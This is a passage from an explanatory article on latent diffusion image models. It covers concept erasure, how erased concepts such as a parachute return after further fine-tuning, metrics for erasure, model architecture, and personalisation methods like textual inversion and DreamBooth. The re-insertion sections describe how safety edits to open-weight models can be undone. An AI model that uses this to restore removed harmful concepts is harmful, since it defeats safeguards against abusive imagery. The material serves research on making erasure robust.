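# Latent diffusion models for text-to-image generation, and why removed concepts can be put back

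## What does it mean to remove a concept from an image model, and to put it back?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Many of the best-known ones are latent diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Because developers train them on vast collections of images from the internet, these models can produce almost anything that people photograph or paint, including things the provider doesn't want them to produce. Concept erasure means editing a trained model so that it no longer produces one chosen thing. Re-insertion means that the model can produce that thing again after someone trains it further, whether or not they intended to bring it back.

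A parachute is a harmless example and one of the ten everyday categories in Imagenette, a small image collection from which several research groups in this field take their test objects. Suppose a model generates pictures of parachutes on request, its provider edits the model until it stops, and somebody later trains it a little more and the parachutes come back.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

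What the provider edits is a file of numbers, the model's weights, which determine what the program computes from its input. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, count 860 million of them in the denoiser (the network that does the actual noise removal) of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model on which a great deal of erasure research runs. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand. Developers start from random values and improve them by gradient descent. The program makes a prediction for a training example; in a diffusion model, it predicts what noise the developers have mixed into a picture. A formula measures the error, L. Calculus then gives, for every weight at once, the rate at which the error would change if that weight changed slightly. This collection of rates is the gradient, ∇L, and each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

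θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and α for the step size. For example, if the model had a single weight of 3 and the error were (θ − 5)², the gradient would be −4. A step size of 0.1 would then move the weight to 3.4 and reduce the error from 4 to 2.56. Training takes a very large number of these steps, using a very large set of captioned pictures.

A file produced this way has no entry for parachutes. The model's ability to produce them is spread over many weights, many of which also help produce other things. An editor can only adjust weights until parachutes stop appearing, and then check what else has changed.

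Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as the original training, but it starts from the weights of a finished model instead of random values and uses a much smaller set of pictures. It takes a tiny fraction of the computation, so hobbyists can do it. However, the update rule doesn't confine the changes to the subject of the new pictures. A training step on photographs of dogs changes whichever weights reduce the error on those photographs, including weights that matter for parachutes.

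A separate network, the text encoder, splits the prompt into words or pieces of words and turns each into a list of numbers called a text embedding, which has 768 entries in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The denoiser receives the list for "parachute" rather than the word itself, and there are far more possible lists than words. Someone who can feed lists directly into the model can therefore request images using lists that no typed prompt would produce.

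### Hosted and open-weight models

Who can remove or restore a concept depends on where the weights are. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. The provider sees each prompt and picture, and can refuse a request, close an account or replace the model at any time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users who download a model can switch off any filter outside it and alter the weights as they like, and that nobody can monitor its use centrally or recall the copies.

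Two OpenAI releases discussed by Casper and colleagues illustrate the last point. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted language model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights it has published and which people now download more than three million times a month.

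The two kinds overlap somewhat. Some providers of hosted models let customers fine-tune them, though only on the provider's machines, where it can monitor them, and outside companies run open-weight models as services of their own. The difference that matters for erasure is whether people the provider cannot observe have the weights.

The open-weight image models used in the research are based on a method that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues published in December 2021 in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They removed noise from a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, instead of the full picture, so training and using the model took much less computation. They also put trained models online. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, two of the same researchers, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, led the work on Stable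 Diffusion, which was first released only to researchers. The public release followed on 22 August 2022. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, explained the excitement by saying that the model resembled OpenAI's DALL-E, except that "they released the whole thing".

Stable Diffusion was a single file of a few gigabytes. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards that came with it. Neither changed what the weights could produce. One was a classifier that screened out unwanted pictures, with settings the user could "readily" adjust. The other was a licence that made users responsible for using the model legally and ethically.

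SDXL, from July 2023, enlarged the denoiser to 2.6 billion weights, and Podell and colleagues again published them. Black Forest Labs, a German-American company, released FLUX.2 on 25 November 2025. According to the launch notice, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025), the company offers the "pro" and "flex" versions as a service and the "dev" version, with 32 billion weights, as a download. The code page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* dates a set of smaller and faster models, "klein", to 15 January 2026. A model with open weights can still be restricted or undisclosed in other ways. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records a non-commercial licence for the "dev" version, a gated download and no list of data sources.

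### Removing a parachute and getting it back

In this literature, a concept is anything that a prompt can name and a picture can show, such as an object, a person, a painter's style or a kind of content. Providers remove concepts mainly to prevent sexual imagery of real people or of children, but also to stop the copying of people's likenesses and artists' styles. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

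The boundaries of a concept are often vague. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, ask whether a model that has lost the style of Van Gogh should also lose that of Edvard Munch, and they have no general answer. The problem also arises with concrete objects. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, erased the concept of a parachute from Stable Diffusion 1.4, some of the resulting pictures lacked only the ribbed texture of the canopy. Someone has to decide whether such pictures still show a parachute before counting how many do.

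Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images, which took 150,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. Gandikota and colleagues wanted an alternative to retraining. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept and a short period of fine-tuning, which steers the model away from its own response to that name.

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, state the aim of such methods as a condition on probabilities. Take any picture x that the original model would produce for the prompt "a parachute". For the same prompt, the edited model should produce x with a probability close to zero:

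p(x | "a parachute"; edited weights) ≈ 0

This is a condition on the model's output for a particular prompt. A model can meet it and still have in its weights most of what it needs to generate an image of a parachute.

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues described their edit as permanent, writing that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Zheng and Yeh tested a similar claim that year. They took models from which ESD had erased a concept and fine-tuned them on pictures of that concept, using ten test objects, including the parachute. The models relearned the concepts within a few passes over a small set of images. The edit was therefore permanent only in the sense that it stays in the model file until someone trains the model again.

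Zheng and Yeh tried to bring the concept back deliberately, as an attacker would. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) showed that a concept can also return when nobody is trying to restore it. The group erased automobiles, ships and birds from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the edited model on other objects. After erasure with ESD, the model produced a recognisable automobile, ship or bird for about 19% of the prompts that asked for one. After the further fine-tuning, it did so for 99%, an effect they called concept resurgence. With a different erasure method, UCE, the share rose only from 2% to 3%, so resurgence is not inevitable. The "unrelated" fine-tuning pictures also still showed objects, and fine-tuning on, say, medical scans might give a different result.

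Papers also use the terms "revival" and "re-learning". Re-insertion is the broad term for any return of a removed concept through later fine-tuning or a learned embedding, and resurgence is re-insertion that nobody intended. The difference matters to a provider because resurgence can happen to a well-meaning user who wanted better pictures of dogs and has no reason to check whether a removed concept has returned.

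### How researchers measure removal and return

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, list three requirements for erasing a concept well. The model should no longer produce the concept (efficacy), should not produce it when prompted with a synonym (generality), and should still produce everything else (specificity). All three describe the model right after the edit, but Aladawi and colleagues note that the field has largely neglected to test whether the erasure survives further training.

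For efficacy the usual measure is target accuracy, the share of generated pictures in which a classifier detects the removed concept. A classifier is a separate program that assigns a label to a picture. Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 pictures with the prompt "an image of a parachute" and ran a standard classifier over them. It gave "parachute" as its first choice for 98.0% of the pictures from the original model, or 490 of the 500. For the edited model the figure was 23.8%, or 119. They repeated this for nine other objects, each time with a fresh edit, and also measured how often the classifier recognised the nine objects that they had left alone. Some of their results, in per cent:

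| Erased object | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after | Accuracy on the other nine before | Accuracy on the other nine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 | 76.0 | 65.4 |
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 78.7 | 71.6 |
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 75.8 | 49.4 |
| Cassette player | 15.6 | 0.6 | 85.1 | 64.5 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 |

Erasing the French horn removed it almost completely, but also cut the model's accuracy on other objects by a third. The church largely remained. Accuracy on the cassette player was 0.6% after the edit, but the original model managed only 15.6%, so a target accuracy means little without the figure from before the edit. The columns for the other objects are needed because a model that produces only grey images also has a target accuracy of zero. Suriyakumar and colleagues, for example, had to leave one method out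 of part of their comparison because it had destroyed the model's ability to produce any images.

The second common measure is CLIP similarity. CLIP is a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. The similarity score measures how well a picture matches a phrase and doesn't require a fixed set of labels. Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten objects, including the parachute, and three painters' styles. The unedited model scored about 30 for CLIP similarity and 78% for target accuracy. After erasure, target accuracy was between 0% and 4.4%, but CLIP similarity fell only to between 19.6 and 24.3. A picture with no trace of the concept still scores around 20, so the useful range is about ten points wide.

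The two measures can also disagree. In the same experiment, the method with the highest remaining CLIP similarity (24.3) had the second-lowest target accuracy (0.6%). Aladawi and colleagues therefore count a concept as back only when the classifier finds it in at least 30% of pictures and the CLIP score is within 0.02 of the original model's (they write the score as a fraction of 1). The edit must also have removed the concept in the first place, or there is nothing to put back. In one of their test cases, the classifier still found golf balls in 80% of pictures after an edit meant to remove them, before any further training.

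Styles are harder to score than objects because they have no agreed boundaries for a classifier to use. Gandikota and colleagues asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture came from a given artist. Genuine works by the artist averaged 3.85 and the unedited model's imitations 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for genuine works by a similar artist. After erasure, the imitations averaged 1.12. People clearly noticed the removal, but the scale is a coarse measure, since even the artist's genuine works averaged below 4.

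Results from different papers are hard to compare. For the same variant of ESD, Gandikota and colleagues report an average target accuracy of 12.6%, while Lu and colleagues report 1.0%, with nine of the ten objects in common. The two groups used different classifiers and ran the erasure for different lengths of time. Comparisons are safest within a single study, between the same model before and after a change. Most of the results also come from one old model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, which Aladawi and colleagues were still using in April 2026, more than three years after its release. A result on its 860-million-weight denoiser may not hold for a model the size of FLUX.2.

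## How does a latent diffusion model turn a sentence into an image?

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.2 differ greatly in size, but both have a text encoder, a denoiser, and a decoder that expands the finished latent into pixels. Erasure methods such as ESD change the denoiser's weights and leave the text encoder and decoder unchanged. Their ability to remove a concept such as a parachute therefore depends on what each part contributes to the image.

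Rombach and colleagues removed noise from latents instead of pixels because working on pixels took so much computation. Training the strongest pixel models took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, a graphics processor common in data centres at the time. Generating 50,000 pictures took about five days on its faster successor, the A100, because a large network had to process every pixel 25 to 1,000 times per picture.

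### The autoencoder

Most of the information in a digital photograph concerns details that people hardly notice, such as the exact shade of each pixel in a patch of sky. Rombach and colleagues call removing this detail perceptual compression. A model then has to learn how the visible things in a picture go together, which they call semantic compression. For example, it has to learn that a canopy belongs above the person hanging from it, and that both usually belong in the sky. A diffusion model that works on pixels has to do both kinds of compression, and it uses computation on every pixel, even where people would hardly notice the detail. Rombach and colleagues trained a separate network, the autoencoder, to do the perceptual compression and left the semantic compression to the diffusion model.

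The autoencoder's encoder E shrinks a picture x to a latent, z = E(x), and its decoder D turns the latent back into a picture, D(z), which should look like x. Training on pixel-by-pixel differences alone gives blurry results, so the training compares features that an image-recognition network extracts from the two pictures. An opposing network also learns to tell patches of reconstructed pictures from patches of real ones, while the autoencoder learns to make them indistinguishable. In the variant used for the text-to-image model, a slight penalty keeps the latent numbers close to a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Another variant rounds each position of the latent to the nearest entry in a learned codebook.

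The autoencoder is trained without captions, so it doesn't link the word "parachute" to anything. Rombach and colleagues trained their autoencoders on OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, and point out that one autoencoder can serve many diffusion models. If an edit changes only the denoiser, the autoencoder can still compress and restore a photograph of a parachute as well as before.

The compression factor f is the height of the picture divided by the height of the latent. Stable Diffusion uses f = 8. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of

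512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values.

Its latent has 64 × 64 positions with four numbers each:

64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values,

which is 48 times fewer. The grid has 64 times fewer positions, but each position holds four numbers instead of three. The four numbers don't stand for colours; the encoder has learned them as a compact description of a small patch. The latent keeps the layout of the picture, so its top left corner describes the top left corner of the image.

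Choosing the factor involves a trade-off, which Rombach and colleagues measured by training six diffusion models with factors from 1 (no compression) to 32. Each model had between 391 and 396 million weights and trained for two million steps on a single A100. The models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, and received a class label instead of a prompt. The table gives the size of the latent grid for a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, the number of pictures each model processed per training step, and the damage done by the autoencoder alone, measured as a Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares two sets of pictures, here originals and reconstructions, by the statistics of features that a recognition network extracts from them, and a lower value is better.

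| Compression factor | Latent grid | FID of reconstructions | Pictures per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 × 256 | no autoencoder | 7 |
| 2 | 128 × 128 | 0.16 | 9 |
| 4 | 64 × 64 | 0.58 | 40 |
| 8 | 32 × 32 | 1.14 | 64 |
| 16 | 16 × 16 | 5.15 | 112 |
| 32 | 8 × 8 | 31.83 | 112 |

The diffusion models learned slowly with factors 1 and 2. With factor 32, the model soon stopped improving because the autoencoder had already discarded too much information. Factors 4 to 16 worked well, and the group chose 4 and 8 as the best after also comparing sampling speed. After two million training steps, the factor 8 model's FID was 38 points lower than the pixel model's.

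The models trained for the same number of steps, but on one A100 the pixel model processed 7 pictures per step and the factor-8 model processed 64. In total, the pixel model processed 14 million pictures and the factor-8 model 128 million, counting repeats. The experiment shows how much more a latent model achieves with a fixed amount of compute, but not how good a pixel model could become with more.

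Factor 4 was also faster than raw pixels in a second task, filling in masked parts of photographs. One pass through the training data took 7.7 hours instead of 20.7, and the model generated 0.97 pictures per second instead of 0.26. Its FID after six passes was 15.2 instead of 24.7.

The decoder can't restore what the encoder discarded. Rombach and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit tasks that need pixel-level accuracy. For SDXL, Podell and colleagues retrained the same autoencoder design with 256 images per step instead of 9, which improved its reconstruction FID from 5.0 to 4.4 on another collection of photographs.

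### Adding noise and learning to predict it

With the autoencoder finished, the developers train the denoiser. They take a captioned picture, compress it, choose one of 1,000 noise levels at random and mix noise into the latent. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, a survey, give the standard formula for the mixture. Written for a latent z, it reads

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

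Here t is the noise level and ε is the noise, one random number from a standard normal distribution for each number in the latent. The signal share ᾱ_t is close to 1 at the lowest noise level and close to 0 at the highest. The square roots keep the variance of the mixture roughly constant. If the latent and the noise both have variance 1, so does the mixture.

Suppose a latent consisted of the single number 2, the noise were −1 and the signal share 0.25. Then

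z_t = 0.5 × 2 + 0.866 × (−1) = 0.134.

Nobody could tell from 0.134 alone that the original was 2. With the right value for the noise, however, the calculation runs backwards:

(0.134 − 0.866 × (−1)) / 0.5 = 2.

Predicting the noise is therefore as good as predicting the clean latent, and noise is what the denoiser of Rombach and colleagues predicts. Its loss, the error that training reduces, is

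L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

In this formula, y is the caption, τ(y) is the output of the text encoder, and ε_θ is the prediction of a denoiser with weights θ. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between true and predicted noise, with one difference for each number in the latent. The average is over pictures, captions, noise levels and random draws of noise. If the denoiser predicted −0.8 in the example instead of −1, the squared error would be 0.04 and the implied latent would be 1.65 instead of 2.

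This loss is a simplified form of a bound on the probability that the model assigns to its training pictures. The original bound weights the noise levels unequally. Rombach and colleagues follow the common practice of weighting them equally, which usually gives better-looking pictures.

The denoiser learns to connect words with shapes because doing so reduces its error, even though the formula has no term for parachutes or any other object. At a high noise level, the latent contains almost no usable signal, so the caption "a parachute over a field" is the best available evidence of where the bright and dark areas lie.

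### From noise to picture

To generate a new picture, the program starts with a latent made entirely of random numbers. The denoiser receives these numbers, the highest noise level and the encoded prompt, and predicts the noise as it did in training. The program uses this prediction to estimate a clean latent.

The estimate is very rough at first because the calculation divides by √ᾱ_t, which is small at high noise levels. At a signal share of 0.25, an error of 0.2 in the predicted noise led to an error of 0.35 in the latent (1.65 instead of 2). At a signal share of 0.01, the same error in the noise leads to an error of about 2. The program therefore moves to a somewhat lower noise level and runs the denoiser again, rather than jumping straight to the estimate.

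The rule for that move is called a sampler. Rombach and colleagues used DDIM, a sampler that can mix the current estimate and the predicted noise in the proportions of the next level. In the example, the program held the value 0.134, a predicted noise of −0.8 and an estimate of 1.65. If the next level has a signal share of 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, the new value is

0.8 × 1.65 + 0.6 × (−0.8) = 0.84.

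The denoiser then makes a new prediction from 0.84, which contains more signal than 0.134 did. The loop continues until the noise level reaches zero. In this form DDIM adds no further randomness, so the same weights, prompt and starting noise always give the same picture. Researchers can therefore run a model before and after an edit with the same prompt and starting noise, and attribute any difference to the edit.

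The sampler doesn't have to visit all 1,000 noise levels. Rombach and colleagues compared runs of between 10 and 200 steps, and used 250 for their main text-to-image results. The early steps largely fix the broad layout, and the later ones refine a nearly finished latent. Podell and colleagues trained a second denoiser on only the 200 lowest noise levels and used it for the end of the process, which improved faces and detailed backgrounds. When people chose their favourite among pictures from four versions of the model, 48.4% of the choices went to SDXL with this refinement and 36.9% to SDXL without it. The rest went to two older Stable Diffusion models.

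The decoder runs only once, at the end, and turns the 16,384 numbers of the finished latent into 786,432 pixel values.

### How the prompt steers the denoiser

The text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the text-to-image model of Rombach and colleagues, a prompt could have up to 77 tokens, each represented by 1,280 numbers. The encoder was a transformer, a network that updates each token's numbers based on all the other tokens, so "parachute" gets different numbers in "a red parachute" and "a parachute regiment". Rombach and colleagues trained this encoder together with the denoiser. Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead uses a ready-made text encoder from CLIP, the model that also supplies the similarity scores for measuring erasure.

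The denoiser itself was a U-Net. This type of network shrinks its grid in stages, which lets it relate distant parts of the picture, and then enlarges it again while restoring local detail from the earlier stages. At several of these stages Rombach and colleagues inserted cross-attention layers, through which the text affects the picture. Each layer has three matrices of learned weights, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and computes

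Q = W_Q · φ(z_t)

K = W_K · τ(y)

V = W_V · τ(y)

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The term φ(z_t) stands for the numbers that the U-Net has computed so far for each position in the grid. From them, W_Q produces a query for every position. The other two matrices, W_K and W_V, take the text as input and produce a key and a value for every token. The layer multiplies each query with each key, and a large product means that the token matters at that position. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query, keeps the products in a manageable range. The softmax function converts them into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average the values. (One line of the paper, on the sizes of the matrices, swaps W_Q and W_V. The formulas above are the correct ones.)

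For example, a prompt might have only two tokens, "red" and "parachute". At a position in the upper half of the picture, the scaled products are 0 for "red" and 2 for "parachute". Softmax raises e to each product, which gives 1 and 7.39, then divides each result by their sum to get weights of 0.12 and 0.88. If the value for "red" is 1 and the value for "parachute" is 3, the layer outputs 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 3 = 2.76. At a position further down, in the grass, the query differs and "parachute" may get a very small weight.

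In this design the prompt affects the image only through W_K and W_V, so editing them is an obvious way to change what a word produces, whether to add a concept or remove one. But to generate a parachute, the model also needs other layers, which turn the output of W_K and W_V into a curved canopy with lines hanging from it. An edit confined to W_K and W_V can break the link between the word and the shape while leaving those other layers unchanged.

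### Guidance

A denoiser trained in this way tends to follow the prompt only loosely. Most systems strengthen the prompt with classifier-free guidance. At every step the program runs the denoiser twice, with the prompt and with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

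Suppose that for one number in the latent the denoiser predicts a noise of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. With a guidance weight w of 7.5, the result is

0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45.

A weight of 1 would give 0.5, the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and a weight of 0 would give the prediction made without the prompt. Developers blank out some captions during training so that the denoiser learns to make predictions without a prompt. The method is called classifier-free guidance because an older method steered the denoiser with a separate classifier, which developers had to train on noisy pictures.

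Guidance has a large effect even at low weights. When Rombach and colleagues generated pictures for captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, a guidance weight of 1.5 lowered the FID from 23.3 to 12.6. Their guided model, with 1.45 billion parameters, came close to GLIDE, a diffusion model with 6 billion parameters and an FID of 12.2. On ImageNet, the same guidance weight lowered the FID of another of their models from 10.6 to 3.6, but it also reduced variety. Precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, rose from 0.71 to 0.87, while recall, roughly the share of real pictures that the model's output covers, fell from 0.62 to 0.48. Generation also slowed from 0.7 to 0.4 pictures per second because each step needed two runs of the denoiser.

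FID only partly reflects which images people prefer. Podell and colleagues found that users strongly preferred SDXL to earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, even though its FID had not improved.

Guidance also affects how completely a concept seems to be erased, because it multiplies any trace of the concept that an edit leaves behind. If the predictions with and without the word "parachute" still differ by 0.02 after the edit, a guidance weight of 7.5 increases the difference to 0.15. Two groups that test the same edited model with different guidance weights may therefore report different target accuracies.

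### What changed between Stable Diffusion and FLUX.2

Newer models have replaced several components of the system described so far. *Lens* (2026), a paper on training image models efficiently, describes a shift from latent diffusion models such as early Stable Diffusion to transformers trained with a method called rectified flow. Stable Diffusion 3 already combined a transformer with rectified flow. *InnoText* (2026), a paper on lettering in pictures, gives much the same history and names FLUX as another example.

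FLUX.2 [dev] has a much larger denoiser and text encoder than earlier Stable Diffusion models. Black Forest Labs describes it as a latent flow-matching model that couples a rectified flow transformer with Mistral-3, a model for language and images with 24 billion weights. The transformer replaces the U-Net and has 32 billion weights, about 37 times as many as the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Mistral-3 serves as the text encoder and is about 29 times the size of SDXL's two text encoders, which had 817 million weights together. The company also retrained the autoencoder from scratch, aiming for latents that are easier for the transformer to learn and still give good pictures. The FLUX.2 pipeline still consists of a text encoder, a denoising network, an autoencoder and a sampler, according to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, which covers a widely used software library for running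 such models.

A transformer treats the latent as a sequence of tokens, one for each small patch of the grid, and lets every token exchange information with every other. In the type of transformer used for Stable Diffusion 3, text and picture tokens go through the same attention layers, so the model has no separate cross-attention layers in which the picture supplies the queries and the text supplies the keys and values. An erasure method that edits W_K and W_V in Stable Diffusion 1.4 therefore can't be applied directly to such a model. Researchers first have to find the weights that play the corresponding role, then test whether editing them has the same effect.

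Rectified flow changes what the denoiser predicts. Yan and colleagues present it as a variant of flow matching, in which the mixture of noise and picture follows a straight line:

z_t = (1 − t) · ε + t · z

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished latent). The network learns to predict the velocity z − ε, which is the direction and distance from the noise to the latent. With the earlier numbers, a noise of −1 and a latent of 2, the velocity is 3. At t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5. Adding half the velocity gives the finished latent, 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

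The program has to take several steps, correcting its direction at each one, because the predicted velocity is not always exactly right. If it were, a single step would be enough. The errors arise because different paths from noise to latent cross. A noise of 2 and a latent of −1 also give 0.5 at the halfway point, but with a velocity of −3. A network trained on squared errors learns the average of the velocities that fit its input. If these two paths were equally likely, the average would be 0, which is wrong for both. Rectified flow adds further rounds of training that straighten the paths, so the program needs fewer steps.

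Developers also shorten the process by distillation, in which they train a copy of the model to reach a similar result in fewer steps. Black Forest Labs' launch notice *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) gives figures for the base and distilled versions of an open-weight model with 5.6 billion weights, released on 15 October 2026. The base version, intended for fine-tuning, takes 50 steps and 1.7 seconds per picture on a GB300, a current Nvidia data-centre processor. The distilled version takes 16 steps and 0.55 seconds. In the company's own evaluations, the new model also beat a larger FLUX.2 model with 9 billion weights.

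### Do leading models still use latents?

Latent diffusion now has serious competition from models that work directly on pixels. Yan and colleagues attribute the renewed interest in pixel models to the detail lost in the autoencoder, which results in smoothed textures, blurred edges and errors in small lettering. They also object that the autoencoder learns to reconstruct images while the denoiser learns to generate them, so the best latent for one task may not be the best for the other. A pixel model can learn everything in one training process.

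A pixel model avoids much of the computation this once required by using large patches. A transformer that cuts a 512 × 512 picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels has 1,024 tokens to process, the same number as if it cut the corresponding 64 × 64 latent into patches of 2 × 2. However, each pixel token has to hold 768 values, compared with 16 for each latent token. Predicting noise for 768 values is hard because every value varies independently, while real pictures are far more regular. According to Yan and colleagues, recent pixel models therefore predict the clean picture instead of the noise, which makes training much faster. Their examples include JiT, a plain transformer with large patches, and HiDream-O1-Image, which puts pixels, text and editing instructions into a single sequence.

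Whether pixel or latent diffusion works better is still unsettled. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites PixelGen, another 2026 paper, whose title claims that pixel diffusion beats latent diffusion. Three months after that study, researchers were still proposing new latent designs, such as *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026). The comparison by Rombach and colleagues, which trained the pixel model on 7 pictures per step, can't settle the question because it used neither large patches nor the computing power now available.

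Autoregressive models generate a picture much as a language model writes text. In the common form that Rombach and colleagues describe, an autoencoder with a codebook turns a picture into a sequence of codes, and a transformer predicts each code from the prompt and the codes before it. These models also compress the picture, but they don't generate it by gradually removing noise. Rombach and colleagues argued that long sequences require a lot of computation, which forces developers to compress heavily, and that arranging a two-dimensional picture in a single line discards useful structure. Their guided latent diffusion model had an FID of 12.6 with 1.45 billion weights, while Make-A-Scene, an autoregressive model with 4 billion, reached 11.8. The two approaches have since begun to merge. *Lens* describes Transfusion, a model that combines next-token prediction with diffusion on numerical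 representations of images.

Latents remain common among open-weight models whose components are known. FLUX.2 uses them, as does Krea 2, which has 12.9 billion weights. According to *Releases*, Hugging Face's release notes for its Diffusers library, Krea 2 decodes its images with the autoencoder from another model, Qwen-Image. Ideogram 4 varies guidance by using a separate network for the prediction without a prompt, according to the same notes.

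It is less clear whether the newest FLUX models use latent diffusion. In July, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) announced a model that learns from images, video and audio together. The Decoder's *Flux 3 generates videos with native audio up to 20 seconds long* reports that a central transformer works on a shared internal representation, with dedicated encoders and decoders for each kind of material. That resembles latent diffusion, but an encoder can also do little more than cut pixels into patches. The launch notice for FLUX 3 Image Klein gives the model's size, speed and memory needs, but not whether it works on latents. The company published the weights and the code for running them, so anyone with the skill can check.

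Outsiders have to rely on what the provider of a hosted model publishes about its design. Podell and colleagues complained in 2023 that this prevented anyone else from assessing such models properly. Black Forest Labs announced FLUX 3.1 Image on 3 December 2026 in *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*. The model is available as a service, and companies that want to fine-tune it can license the weights. Users of the service can measure how often a prompt produces a parachute, but without the weights they can't test whether a little more training would change how often it appears.

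## How is a finished model taught a new concept?

Stable Diffusion can draw dogs, but not a particular family's dog, because no caption in its training data linked a name to that animal. A longer prompt helps only partly. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) showed people four photographs of an object and asked for a description from which an artist could recreate it. When the group used these descriptions of up to 30 words as prompts, the pictures showed, for example, a teapot's most prominent features but not its colour pattern. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) spent several rounds refining a prompt for a yellow alarm clock with a large yellow 3 on its face, but OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen still struggled to show that 3 as separate from the ordinary numerals.

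Both groups therefore trained the model on a handful of photographs of the subject, which researchers call personalisation. Zheng and Yeh describe several such methods in a common notation. In its simplest form, the loss is

L(φ) = average of ‖ε − ε_θ,φ(z_t, t, c)‖²

This is the noise-prediction error from the original training. The noisy latent z_t now comes from the user's pictures, and c is the encoded prompt that names the new concept. The new symbol φ stands for the numbers that training may change, and the methods differ mainly in which numbers φ includes.

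### Textual inversion

A text encoder first looks up each token in a table, which holds one list of numbers per token, and only then lets the tokens influence one another. Gal and colleagues insert an entry for an invented word, written S\*, and keep every weight of the text encoder and the denoiser fixed. The training begins with a copy of the entry for a rough description, such as "cat". It pairs three to five photographs of the subject, preferably in different poses and settings, with neutral prompts such as "a photo of S\*". At each step the program changes only the numbers in the new entry:

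v ← v − α∇_v L

This is the usual gradient step, except that it updates v, the text embedding of S\*, instead of the weights. The program computes the gradient by backpropagating through the denoiser and the text encoder, but changes neither.

A learned word for Stable Diffusion 1.4 consists of 768 numbers, which take up about 3 kilobytes at four bytes each. The denoiser has about 1.1 million times as many weights.

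The user can then type S\* like any other word, for example in "an oil painting of S\*". The method also works for styles, using training prompts such as "a painting in the style of S\*". A prompt can contain two learned words, but Gal and colleagues could not get the model to place two learned objects side by side.

The group also tested whether two or three learned words would describe a subject better than one. The likeness was about the same, but the pictures followed the rest of the prompt much less closely. In general, embeddings farther from those of real words gave a better likeness but were harder to combine with other instructions.

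On the likeness score used by Gal and colleagues, the generated pictures resembled the training photographs about as much as the photographs resembled one another. However, the score compares CLIP features, which reflect what a picture shows more than its exact shape. Gal and colleagues acknowledge this and report that their method often captures an object's general character but not its precise form.

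### DreamBooth

Ruiz and colleagues got their best likenesses by training all layers of the denoiser on three to five photographs of the subject. For a particular dog, they captioned each photograph "a [V] dog", where [V] is an identifier that stands for that dog alone.

The choice of identifier matters because the model already associates most words with something. With an English word such as "special", training would first have to undo the old meaning. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" isn't much better, since the text encoder may split it into single letters and digits, which also have strong associations. DreamBooth instead uses a short sequence of rare tokens, found by searching the encoder's vocabulary. It leaves the embeddings of these tokens unchanged and changes how the denoiser responds to them.

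The ordinary noun in the caption lets the training build on what the model has already learned about dogs. Ruiz and colleagues tested this on five subjects and scored likeness with DINO, an image-recognition network that learned without labels and is therefore better than CLIP at telling apart two objects of the same kind. The score was 0.744 with the correct noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When they called a backpack a "can", some of the generated backpacks were cylindrical.

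But using the noun has a side effect. If every training picture of "a [V] dog" shows the same animal, the model gradually starts to draw that animal for "a dog" as well. Ruiz and colleagues call this language drift, after a similar effect in language models. To counter it, they have the original model generate ordinary dogs before the training begins, and add those pictures to the loss:

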